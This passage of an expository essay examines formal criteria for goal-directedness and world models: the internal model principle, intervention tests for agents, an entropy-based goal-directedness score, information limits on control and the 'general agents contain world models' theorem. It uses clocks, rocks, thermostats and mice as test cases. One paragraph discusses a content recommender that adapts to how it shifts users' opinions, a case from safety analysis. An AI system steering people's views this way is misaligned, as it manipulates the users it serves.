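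Such limits do change which behaviours a goal can single out. In a simple version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver must take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether she has already passed one. If she always exits, she takes the first, and if she never exits, she misses both. If she exits with probability p each time, she succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which peaks at 1/4 when p = 1/2. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is therefore the only best policy among drivers without memory, but the theorem shows that it can't be the only best policy once drivers with memory are included.

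A limit on memory might make some contrived attributions of goals harder to defend, because a system with little memory couldn't follow a long list of arbitrary instructions. But the limit wouldn't exclude the rock or the lectern, since staying put requires no memory.

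## Does it help to require that the system's actions make a difference?

A rock can pass the tests based on utility functions without affecting anything, and the controller in the internal model principle can likewise meet the theorem's conditions. Harwood's *The Internal Model Principle* summarises the theorem as the claim that if two systems evolve jointly and one is autonomous, the two match at some level of coarse-graining. We may call the autonomous one a "controller" and the other its "environment", but the theorem doesn't require the controller to act, and the joint rule α can hide the fact that it doesn't act.

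### Influence in each direction

Harwood has proposed several changes to the principle, some of which concern cause and effect. A change in the world should cause a change in the controller's model of it, and the controller should have explicit actions that change the world. The model should also cover bad states, because an agent has to get from bad states to good ones.

To state the first two demands exactly, we can split the joint dynamics into a rule for the environment, f, and a rule for the controller, g:

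α(s, w) = (f(s, w), g(s, w)).

The world affects the controller if g(s, w) ≠ g(s′, w) for some s, s′ and w. The controller affects the world if f(s, w) ≠ f(s, w′) for some s, w and w′. The thermostat meets both conditions, because the temperature can change its setting and its setting can change the temperature.

| System | Does the world affect it? | Does it affect the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Two unconnected clocks | No | No |
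| Rock on the beach | Only at the first wave | No |
| Suspension spring | Yes | No |
| Tracker on the ring | Yes | No |
| Doorstop | No | Only if we count "removed" as one of its states |
| Locked pendulum clocks | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes |

The first requirement excludes the clocks, and it also excludes the rock if the influence has to continue after the first wave. The second requirement is too strict because it excludes the tracker, which controls its distance from the target.

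Two-way influence creates a loop, but the loop may not control anything. A microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker changes the sound in the room, which in turn affects the microphone, until the system howls. Harwood's requirement that a system correct bad states excludes the microphone if silence is the good state. It doesn't exclude the locked pendulum clocks, which restore the gap between them after a push, unless we have a reason to deny that this gap is their target.

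These changes would leave little of the original theorem. Its feedback condition prevents the environment from affecting the controller anywhere in the good set, so the first requirement can hold only outside that set, as it does for the tracker. Covering a controller that keeps correcting itself from observation would require a different theorem.

### A modified principle with a plan

One attempt at such a theorem, written in response to Harwood's criticisms, drops the feedback condition and gives the controller a plan. The map γ still reads off the controller's present state. A second map gives the state that the controller will enter next:

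plan(x) = γ(α(x)).

An outsider who doesn't know α can put any joint state to the controller and find out what it plans. The outsider then knows that the next joint state must be one of

M(x) = {y : γ(y) = plan(x)}.

The modified principle defines the controller's internal model as this relation between x and its possible successors. If M(x) contains only one state for every x, the model is exact.

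Suppose two unconnected clocks, one in Brighton and one in Aberystwyth, each show only a.m. or p.m. From (a.m., a.m.), the Aberystwyth clock is due to show p.m., so the next joint state is either (a.m., p.m.) or (p.m., p.m.). If we also know that the clocks always agree, only (p.m., p.m.) is left. The same reasoning would work for clocks that we know always disagree. The model therefore contains the Aberystwyth clock's behaviour, and we supply the link to Brighton, as we did with the original principle.

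The proposal's other examples are two controllers that move an object along a line towards position 0. The joint state is (p, c), where p is the position and c, which is −1, 0 or 1, is the distance the object moves at the next step. The better controller follows the rule

α(p, c) = (p + c, −sign(p + c)).

From (2, 0), the system goes to (2, −1), (1, −1) and then (0, 0), where it stays. The controller plans c = 0 in exactly three states, (0, 0), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If we know that the system never leaves these three states, we can work out how it moves among them, because only (0, 0) has c = 0, so all three must lead there.

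The other controller avoids changing its setting. We can reproduce its behaviour with a rule that keeps c whenever the next position is 0, and otherwise turns the object towards 0. It never reaches (0, 0) from anywhere else. Instead it ends up in the loop

(1, −1) → (0, −1) → (−1, 1) → (0, 1) → (1, −1).

There are 4⁴ = 256 possible update rules on these four states. The controller's plans leave two possible successors for each state, which reduces the number of rules to 2⁴ = 16. If we also know that no two states have the same successor, only four rules remain.

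The paper that introduces the modified principle accepts that there is nothing to prove, since the relation only restates the assumption about the plan. It suggests reading the relation as a definition. The paper also concedes that the conditions are still easy to satisfy, and it leaves randomness and the controller's effectiveness to later work.

The modified principle doesn't detect action either. Suppose we disconnect the motor from the better controller, so that the object stays at p whatever the controller does:

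α′(p, c) = (p, −sign(p + c)).

The plans are still the same in every state, so M is unchanged, although the controller now moves nothing. The proposal's answer to the demand for explicit actions is that a controller that always stays in one state therefore has no effect on the rest of the world and conveys no information. But whether a system changes state does not determine whether it affects anything else. A doorstop holds the door without changing state, and the Aberystwyth clock changes state every hour without affecting anything.

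### Changing how the world works

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would choose its actions by a different rule if those actions had different effects. In their example, a rock that blocks a pipe fails this test because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. To make this precise, they give each ordinary variable a second variable, its *mechanism*, the rule that determines the ordinary variable from its causes.

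In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. If we now put the cheese on the left nine times in ten, left becomes the better choice. Left is also better if we leave the cheese alone and make the mouse slip three times in four.

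If we moved the cheese once, after the mouse had chosen, the mouse would have no chance to respond. An intervention on a mechanism instead changes the rule and lets the mouse learn about the change. For instance, we could put the mouse in the grid many times under the new rule until its behaviour settled.

The procedure for finding agents has three steps:

1. Hold everything else fixed, change the mechanism of one variable, W, and see whether the mechanism of another variable, V, changes. If it does, draw an arrow from the first mechanism to the second.
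2. Stop W from affecting anything further on. Keep the arrow as a candidate only if V's mechanism still responds to W's.
3. Stop V from affecting anything. The arrow passes if V's mechanism no longer responds.

If an arrow passes, V is a decision and W is something the agent wants for its own sake. The arrow from the cheese to the mouse's choice passes, but the arrow from the ice fails at step 2, because the mouse would ignore the ice if its position had no effect on whether it got the cheese. Step 3 removes responses that are unrelated to the system's own effects.

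The procedure can correct mistakes in safety analysis. Some researchers had proposed that a content recommender should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, so that it would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers often build such a model from data on how people reacted to earlier recommendations. If people reacted differently, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. The system would then be adapting to how it influences people, which the original diagram did not show.

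### The trivial systems under intervention

The table applies the procedure to some of the trivial systems. "Behaviour" here means how often the system does each thing once it has settled.

| System | Change to the world | Does its behaviour change? | And if its own effects are cut off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aberystwyth clock | The Brighton clock runs faster | No | No |
| Rock on the beach | The first wave is high more often | Yes, it lands on the beach more often | Yes |
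| Locked pendulum clock | The other clock runs slower | Yes, it slows down | Yes |
| Thermostat alone | The heater cools the room | No, its switching rule stays the same | No |
| Thermostat with its designers | The heater cools the room | Yes, they reverse the switch | No |

To count as an agent, a system must have a "yes" followed by a "no". Only the thermostat considered together with its designers has this pattern, because designers who knew that the heater wasn't connected to the room would have no reason to reverse the switch.

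The pendulum clocks are the most informative case because each responds to the other. Kenton and colleagues allow no loops among the ordinary variables, so we take the first clock's motion in one swing and the second clock's motion in the next. With the same separate speeds as before, 1.05 and 0.95, and a coupling strength of 0.12, the clocks run together at 1.00. If we slow the second clock's separate speed to 0.94, they run together at 0.995. If a motor instead drives the second pendulum at 0.95, the first clock can no longer affect it but still follows it at 0.95. When we slow the motor to 0.94, the first clock also slows to 0.94. Step 3 therefore excludes the first clock, because it responds to the second clock whether or not it can influence that clock.

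Requiring that the system's actions make a difference improves on tests that require only mutual influence or recovery from a push, but some trivial systems still pass. Suppose a cube-shaped stone lies in a stream, and the current topples it unless it rests on one particular face. Sooner or later it lands on that face and stays there. If we turn the current so that a different face is stable, the stone ends up on that face instead. If the current toppled the stone equally often whichever face was down, changing the current's strength would not affect how often each face was down in the long run. So under this test, the stone's resting face is a "decision", and its goal is to avoid being toppled.

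Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds exactly the right agents under five assumptions. One is that only decisions have mechanisms with an incoming arrow that passes steps 2 and 3. The stone violates this assumption, so it doesn't contradict the theorem. They acknowledge that the procedure may generate false positives without the stronger assumptions. The proof therefore covers only systems in which nothing except decisions adapts in this way, and we have to establish separately that a given system is one of them.

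### Frozen policies and thermometers

The procedure also excludes systems that many people would call agents. A program trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results, usually keeps a fixed policy after training, so it would carry on as before if its actions started to have different effects. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent but generally not the trained policy. A torpedo that steers towards a ship would also fail, because it would steer away if someone reversed the connection to its rudder. A thermostat would pass on its own, without counting its designers, if it had an extra part that checked whether the room warms up when the heater is on and reversed the switch if it doesn't.

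Their defence is that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. This is plausible for the thermostat and the torpedo. But a positive result may then refer to a designer who is no longer there, even though the torpedo is still heading for the ship, and predicting what a device will do next requires examining the device itself.

Including the creation process also makes the test harder to carry out. We can ask living engineers what they would have built if heaters cooled rooms, and we can retrain a small program in a changed simulation, but we can't rerun the evolution of the mouse in a world where cheese is poisonous. Even for the mouse in the grid, measuring a mechanism with complete precision would take infinitely many trials.

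The test's result depends largely on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues show this with a model of a thermometer in which the variables are its blueprint, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
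| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

In the second row, the thermometer counts as a decision, although it doesn't control anything. Kenton and colleagues consider this reasonable because somebody decided to make that kind of thermometer. But a person who didn't already know about the designer couldn't tell from this model that the decision was made elsewhere.

The number of agents the procedure finds can also depend on which variables are included. In one common design for learning programs, an "actor" picks the action that a "critic" scores most highly, and the critic adjusts its scores to match the reward. The procedure finds two agents with different goals when all the variables are included, but only one when there are fewer. It also counts a person and a robot that share a goal as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues accept that this is a mistake and hope to correct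 it.

### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, objects that Kenton and colleagues' procedure depends on which variables are mechanisms, but they don't specify what makes a variable a mechanism. If the cheese's position is an ordinary variable that the mouse can see, they find no agent, but if we relabel the same position as a mechanism, they find one.

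The paper replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score, which it calls *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. Suppose we want to know how strongly a system pursues a utility function u. For every level of expected utility that some policy could reach, we take the most random policy that reaches it, so that we assume nothing about the system except how well it does. For a single decision d made after observing s, these policies have the form

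π_β(d | s) = exp(β · u(d, s)) / Σ exp(β · u(d′, s)),

where the sum covers all the options d′. The number β measures competence. At β = 0 the choice is completely random, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain. We then find the β that best predicts the system's actual policy, π, and compare the result with random guessing among n options:

score = max over β of E_π[ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n)].

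If there are several decisions, we add up the terms for all of them.

For example, let a mouse see which side the cheese is on and go towards it 80% of the time. It gets a utility of 1 with the cheese and −1 without it. The best β has to make the right choice 80% likely, so e^β/(e^β + e^−β) = 0.8, which gives β = ln 2. The score is then

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. The paper mentions that we could instead give such a mouse a negative score. Without this change, a thermostat wired backwards could score as highly as one that works.

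The paper proves that the score is zero if the system's decisions have no causal influence on the utility. In that case all policies have the same expected utility, and the most random policy with that utility is random choice, so the best prediction is no better than guessing. The Aberystwyth clock therefore scores zero for any goal that concerns only the Brighton clock.

### How the clock can still get full marks

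The result doesn't exclude the Aberystwyth clock if the goal is for the two clocks to agree, since that clock would break the agreement by stopping. Suppose each hour it can either advance or stay where it is, and every hour of agreement is worth 1. If the clocks start in agreement, advancing every hour is the only optimal policy, so the clock gets the highest possible score, ln 2 (about 0.69) per hour.

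The clock's score is instead zero if all 144 joint states are equally likely at the start. The paper shows that as β increases, prediction accuracy rises at a rate equal to the system's expected utility minus that of π_β. So in problems of this kind, the score is zero exactly when the system has the same expected utility as random choice. A clock that always advances keeps its starting offset, so it agrees with Brighton one hour in twelve on average, as would a clock that advanced or stayed at random.

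The table compares the clock with the tracker over 100 steps. The tracker also moves on or stays put at each step, and it scores 1 for each step on which it shares the target's square.

| System | Starting states | Score per step |
|---|---|---|
| Aberystwyth clock | Clocks agree | 0.69 |
| Aberystwyth clock | All 144 equally likely | 0 |
| Tracker | Tracker on the target | 0.69 |
| Tracker | All 144 equally likely | 0.69 |

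Starting from bad states separates the two systems, as Harwood's correction requirement would suggest. The score also handles the tracker better than the requirement that a controller affect its environment does. The tracker doesn't move the target, but it does affect whether the two share a square. Both results depend on the goal and starting states we choose.

The rock in the pipe is harder to exclude. If it could have had any of ten sizes, and only its actual size blocks the pipe, it scores ln 10, or about 2.3, for blocking the pipe, more than three times the score of the perfect mouse. This makes sense if the score measures the evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, as the paper interprets it. A rock that fits exactly gives us some reason to suspect that somebody put it there, but one of many rocks could also fit by chance and get the same score.

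### What a score of zero means

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test the score on cases in which the system can't make a difference. If there is no cheese in the grid, nothing the mouse does can get it any, so wandering about is as good as any other behaviour. A "cheese-craving stone" that can't move has no effect on whether it gets cheese either. The score is zero in both cases, but no behaviour could score higher. So they argue that a zero doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal, only that its behaviour can't reveal one.

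In another of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They doubt whether the theorem about causal influence applies, since we can still describe the mouse as choosing between different paths. The definition gives a clear answer without the theorem. If the utility is the same on every path, random choice does as well as anything else and the score is zero. If falling in sooner counts as better, the mouse's choice matters and the score may be positive. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the result depends on how we describe the situation, but the score is well defined once we choose a description.

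A thermostat can also score zero while doing its job. Suppose we judge each setting only by whether the room will be between 19 and 25 °C one step later. The thermostat keeps the room between 20 and 24 °C, and from any of those temperatures, both settings keep the room within the acceptable range for the next step. Every policy does equally well, so the score is zero. If we judge the thermostat over a hundred steps, random switching would sometimes let the room get too hot or too cold, so the thermostat's score is positive. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* acknowledges more generally that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that there is none.

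### Experiments on a cliff

The paper's experiments use a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where a simulated agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row, and at each step there is a 30% chance that wind pushes the agent one extra square up. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the goal, −10 for the cliff, and −1 for every other square.

In the first experiment, the agent made a growing share of its moves at random. Its score for the true reward was 2.4 when 10% of its moves were random, 0.20 at 50%, and below 0.01 from 70% upwards. The second experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. The table also gives the highest score found for any reward that a small neural network could represent, averaged over several runs.

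| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Highest score found for any reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

According to the paper, the score for the true reward falls as the task gets easier, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. That fits the first three rows, but the score rises in the fourth. The other score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so it seems to want only those. If the network could represent the true reward, the search over many rewards should have found one that scored at least as high. In the first row it found a lower score, which can happen because the search doesn't always reach the maximum.

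The drop from 37.8 for an optimal policy to 2.4 for one with 10% random moves is very steep, if the set-ups were otherwise the same. A likely reason is that the policies π_β make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas random moves are as common beside the cliff as anywhere else. A system that pursues a goal but sometimes slips, with serious slips as likely as minor ones, could therefore score far lower than its competence would suggest.

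### Which variables, and which disturbances?

The score avoids one kind of trivial goal by leaving the system's own actions out of the utility function. If they were included, every deterministic system would get the maximum score, as with Shah's utility functions. A language model, for example, would seem to be aiming at exactly the text it writes. Researchers therefore have to decide which effects of the actions to consider, and if they leave out the one the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

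Researchers also need to run other policies in the same environment to compute the score, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough. The paper warns that the calculation may be unmanageable for large systems. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the score treats the system as acting alone. When two mice race for one piece of cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. A researcher then has to assume something about how each mouse reasons about the other, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

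Two policies that differ only in their first move can have very different scores if that move takes them to different parts of the environment, where they face different decisions from then on. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests that scoring systems under interventions, as Kenton and colleagues do with their yes-or-no test, might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the observed behaviour. The clock shows why this could work, since moving its hand once permanently ends its agreement with the other clock. But it would still get the maximum score in any set of trials that always started with the two clocks synchronized.

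## Does it help to require success at many tasks?

The synchronised clock scores well partly because its task is easy. The Brighton clock always advances by one hour, so a clock that does the same thing every hour is always right. Causal tests try to exclude such systems by changing how the world works. We can instead make the task harder by using an unpredictable environment or many different goals.

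### What a random environment excludes

Suppose a fair coin decides each hour whether the Brighton clock advances or stays where it is. The Aberystwyth clock receives no signal from Brighton, so the toss can't affect its next move. Whatever rule it follows, it has a 1 in 2 chance of matching the Brighton clock's move each hour, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten moves in a row. More generally, if no possible next state of the environment ever has a probability above 99%, an autonomous controller's chance of keeping a one-to-one match for n steps is at most 0.99ⁿ, which is below 1% for 500 steps.

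The rock on the beach fails when the waves are random, for the same reason, but other trivial systems still pass. The suspension spring follows randomly uneven ground because the ground pushes on it. A doorstop holds a door open whichever way a random draught blows, because it doesn't have to match the draught. To exclude the doorstop, we need to know which results a controller can achieve without observing anything.

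### How much is an observation worth?

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare *open-loop* control, in which the controller acts without observing the system, with *closed-loop* control, in which it observes first. Let X be the system's state before the action, X′ its state afterwards, and C the state of the controller, which selects the action. Their theorem is

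H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X; C).

The left side is the number of bits of uncertainty that the controller removes. B is the most that any one action could remove without observation. I(X; C) is the *mutual information*, the number of bits that the controller's state gives about the system's state. Each bit of observation can therefore improve control by at most one bit.

Their example is a single bit that the controller can either leave alone or flip. A lamp with a pull cord works the same way. Suppose the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and we want to be certain of its final state. If we can't see the lamp, pulling the cord just swaps the two states, so the uncertainty remains 1 bit. If we look first and pull only when the lamp is on, it always ends up off. The observation provided 1 bit and removed 1 bit of uncertainty. If we misread the lamp 10% of the time, it ends up on 10% of the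 time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The faulty observation provided 0.53 bits and removed the same amount of uncertainty.

Turning off a lamp with a switch marked "off" doesn't require any observation, because moving the switch to "off" has the same result whether the lamp was on or not. Touchette and Lloyd call such actions dissipative. For this lamp B is 1 bit, so the theorem allows I(X; C) to be zero. The doorstop is similar, since one fixed action keeps the door open against any draught.

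Touchette and Lloyd explain in a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, that B has to cover every possible starting distribution, not just the actual one. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. One action moves a ball from box 1 or 2 into box 1 and leaves boxes 3 and 4 alone. The other moves a ball from box 3 or 4 into box 1, from box 1 to box 3, and from box 2 to box 4. Without observation, either action removes only half a bit. If we learn whether the ball is in one of the first two boxes or one of the last two, which is 1 bit of information, we can always get it into box 1 and remove all 2 bits. This doesn't violate the theorem, because B is 1 bit, not half a bit. Either action removes a whole bit when the ball is equally likely to be in either of the two boxes that the action merges.

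We can use the theorem as a test, because a controller that removes more than B bits of uncertainty must have information about the system. The clocks, the rock and the doorstop all fail. The thermostat passes because it narrows the range of possible temperatures by heating cold rooms and cooling hot ones. Always heating or always cooling would shift every possible temperature by one degree and leave the range just as wide.

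The result still depends on how we describe the system. If we treat the slope of a bowl as one fixed action, the ball needed no observation to reach the bottom. But the ball passes if we describe the slope as a controller that "chooses" to push it left or right depending on where it is. The theorem also considers only information about the system's present state. A light sensor that pulls the lamp's cord whenever it detects light controls the lamp perfectly without predicting anything. Like the original good regulator theorem, this one measures only uncertainty, so a sensor that is always wrong does as well as one that is always right. Touchette and Lloyd accept that control requires more than low entropy.

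### Storing information before the task is known

The light sensor never needs more than one bit because it has only one task. Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* strengthens the original theorem by adding tasks. The regulator receives some information and stores part of it before it receives its task.

Suppose a porter reads a weather forecast in the morning and may keep a note of it. He learns in the evening which of two tasks he has, predicting the weather or deciding whether to take an umbrella. Getting wet is four times as bad as carrying an umbrella, and carrying one is equally inconvenient in any weather, so he should take it if the chance of rain is above 25%.

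| Forecast | Chance of rain | Best prediction | Umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | Dry | Leave it |
| B | 40% | Dry | Take it |
| C | 40% | Dry | Take it |
| D | 80% | Rain | Take it |

If the porter only has to predict the weather, his note needs two values, one for D and one for the rest. If either task may come up, it needs three, because A and B now require different decisions. It never needs to distinguish B from C. The shortest sufficient note therefore has exactly one value for each chance of rain.

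Wentworth proves this in general for a regulator that makes optimal decisions and stores as little information as possible in its note. The posterior is the set of probabilities that follow from the information the regulator receives. If two pieces of information give the same posterior, the same decisions are best for every task, so a minimal note doesn't distinguish them. Wentworth assumes that different posteriors lead to different best decisions in at least one task, so the note has to distinguish those. The note therefore matches the posterior one to one, and in this sense it is a model.

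The assumption that every difference matters in some task rules out a regulator that always does the same thing. If the porter's only job is to keep a door ajar, and a wedge always works, he can leave his note blank. Once the tasks include predicting the weather, no single response is best after both A and D. The other assumptions are needed because otherwise the porter could reread the forecast in the evening instead of writing a note, or store the whole newspaper without penalty.

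The note could read "predict dry, take the umbrella" instead of "40%", since the two match one to one, so it doesn't have to look like a model. The theorem determines which distinctions the regulator stores, but not in what form, and it doesn't cover how the weather changes from day to day. Real neural networks neither make perfect decisions nor store only the minimum, so one reader of the post went too far in concluding that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models.

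### Goals of increasing depth

The theorem in *General agents contain world models*, by Richens, Abel and colleagues, does not require the agent to make perfect decisions or use minimal storage, and the world model in the theorem covers how the environment changes. The environment is a *controlled Markov process* with a finite number of states and at least two actions. For each state s and action a, there is a fixed probability P that the next state is s′. For example, a sticky door might open 70% of the time when a robot pushes it. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other and to see the current state, although Cifuentes later removed the second requirement.

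A simple goal is for a state or an action to occur now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these sub-goals, and its *depth* n is the number of sub-goals. "Go to the kitchen, turn on the dishwasher, then return to the charger" has a depth of 3. A goal can also include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or telling an engineer that it is broken.

An agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and gives the next action. Richens and colleagues allow it to make mistakes, up to a maximum failure rate δ. For every goal of depth n or less, they require

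probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible probability of success.

Under the regret bound, if the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.5, the agent has to succeed at least 40% of the time.

### Recovering the probabilities from the agent's choices

An outsider can find out how often the door opens by giving the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. The robot can push straight away, in which case the door must open at most k times in ten later attempts, or wait for one step, in which case the door must open more than k times in those attempts. Either way, it has to make all ten attempts and can't affect how often they work. Its best option is the likelier alternative, and its first action shows which one it chose.

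| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

As k rises, a perfect robot switches to "at most k" when k reaches 7. The outsider estimates the probability as (7 − ½)/10 = 0.65, close to the true value of 0.7. If δ is 0.5, the robot may choose the less likely alternative if it is at least half as likely as the other. It could then switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives estimates from 0.55 to 0.75. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome produces a complete table of estimates, P̂, which Richens and colleagues call a world model.

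They prove that the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Ten attempts correspond to a depth of 21, because each attempt takes two sub-goals and the first action takes one. With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.5, the limit on the error is 0.20 at a depth of 21, 0.065 at 201 and 0.020 at 2,001. So an agent that often fails must still have accurate information if it meets the bound for very long goals. But it can ignore rare events. If the door opened only once in 1,000 attempts, the limit at a depth of 201 would be 0.0045, more than four times the probability of 0.001.

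Richens and colleagues describe the goals as simple, but the goal for the door has 1,024 alternatives when written out in full, one for each possible series of ten results. It is also close to a direct question about the probability, because an agent that can bet correctly on how often the door will open must have information about how often it opens. The conclusion is therefore less surprising than the title suggests. However, the proof requires success at only a small set of these goals, and the experiments use simpler ones, such as a choice between ten openings in a row and a certain number of failures in a row.

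### Short-sighted agents and the experiments

The result doesn't hold for agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. If a door is as likely to open when pushed as when pulled, either choice is optimal, whether the chance is 1% or 99%. Richens and colleagues use this case to prove that an outsider can't infer any limit on these probabilities from an optimal short-sighted agent's choices.

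In the experiments, the environment had 20 states, 5 actions and random transition probabilities. The researchers trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour and then estimated the probabilities from the agents' choices.

| Training steps | Average error at depth 10 | Average error at depth 100 | Average error at depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
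| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the regret bound. The method still worked because the agents performed well on average. This is useful because few real agents would meet the bound for every goal.

The researchers built a world model into each agent, so the experiments don't test whether capable agents acquire one. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and planned with those estimates. The outsider's method recovered the probabilities without access to the agents' internal model. The method's errors barely fall beyond a depth of 100, probably because the remaining error comes from the agents' own estimates.

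An agent can also succeed at many goals in one environment without learning everything about it. If two variables always change together, the agent can plan well without knowing which one causes the other. Richens and colleagues point out that the agent would need to know this to cope with changes in the environment itself.

### Do actions and goal inputs settle the question in advance?

This theorem doesn't apply to clocks or rocks, because neither receives goals and the rock has no actions to choose from. We could say that the Aberystwyth clock has two actions, "advance" and "stay", but it would still fail. The goals "advance now" and "stay now" are each achievable with certainty, but a clock that always advances never achieves the second, so its failure rate is 1. The same argument excludes every deterministic system that ignores the goal it receives. Inventing a utility function that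 the rock maximises wouldn't make it pass, because someone else sets the goals and success depends on what actually happens.

Before we can apply the theorem, we have to identify the system's actions and its goal input. This is easy for a robot that takes instructions. For an animal, we might count hunger and thirst as goal inputs, but then we are already treating the animal as something that pursues goals. We therefore can't use the theorem to find the agents in an unfamiliar system or to determine their boundaries.

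The regret bound is a real requirement that we can test, and most devices with actions and a goal input would fail it, so the theorem need not assume its conclusion. For example, we could treat the wind's direction as a weathervane's goal input. The vane would then achieve any goal that consists of a single direction. But the wind's direction can't encode a choice between two long sequences, and the proof gets all its information from such choices.

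### What the requirement costs

A thermostat has one fixed goal and ignores any other, so its failure rate is 1, like the clock's. Wentworth's theorem doesn't apply to it either, because a single task doesn't make every difference in the environment matter. The table compares the requirements.

| System | Works in a random environment? | Removes more uncertainty than a blind action could? | Pursues whatever goal it receives? |
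|---|---|---|---|
| Aberystwyth clock | No | No | No |
| Rock on the beach | No | No | No |
| Doorstop | Yes | No | No |
| Ball in a bowl | Yes | Depends on the description | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robot that meets the regret bound | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last requirement clearly excludes the ball, but it also excludes the thermostat. A bacterium that only swims towards food would fail too, however good it is at that. An animal that can learn almost any task by trial and error might also fail, because the regret bound counts its early failures.

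The theorems don't apply to such systems, so they don't show that these systems lack models. A researcher who used the regret bound as a test for agency would therefore miss any agent with a single goal.

Richens and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. They contrast this with the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that the world is its own best model, so intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations. Their theorem counts against Brooks's view only for agents that pursue many long goals, so a thermostat can still work by sensing the room's temperature, without a model of the room.

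Adding a dial to the thermostat gives it a goal input, and it can then bring the room to any temperature on the dial. But it still can't follow an instruction such as "20 °C, then 23 °C, then 20 °C again", or choose the more achievable of two such sequences. The theorem still doesn't apply to it, although it controls the room's temperature just as well as before.
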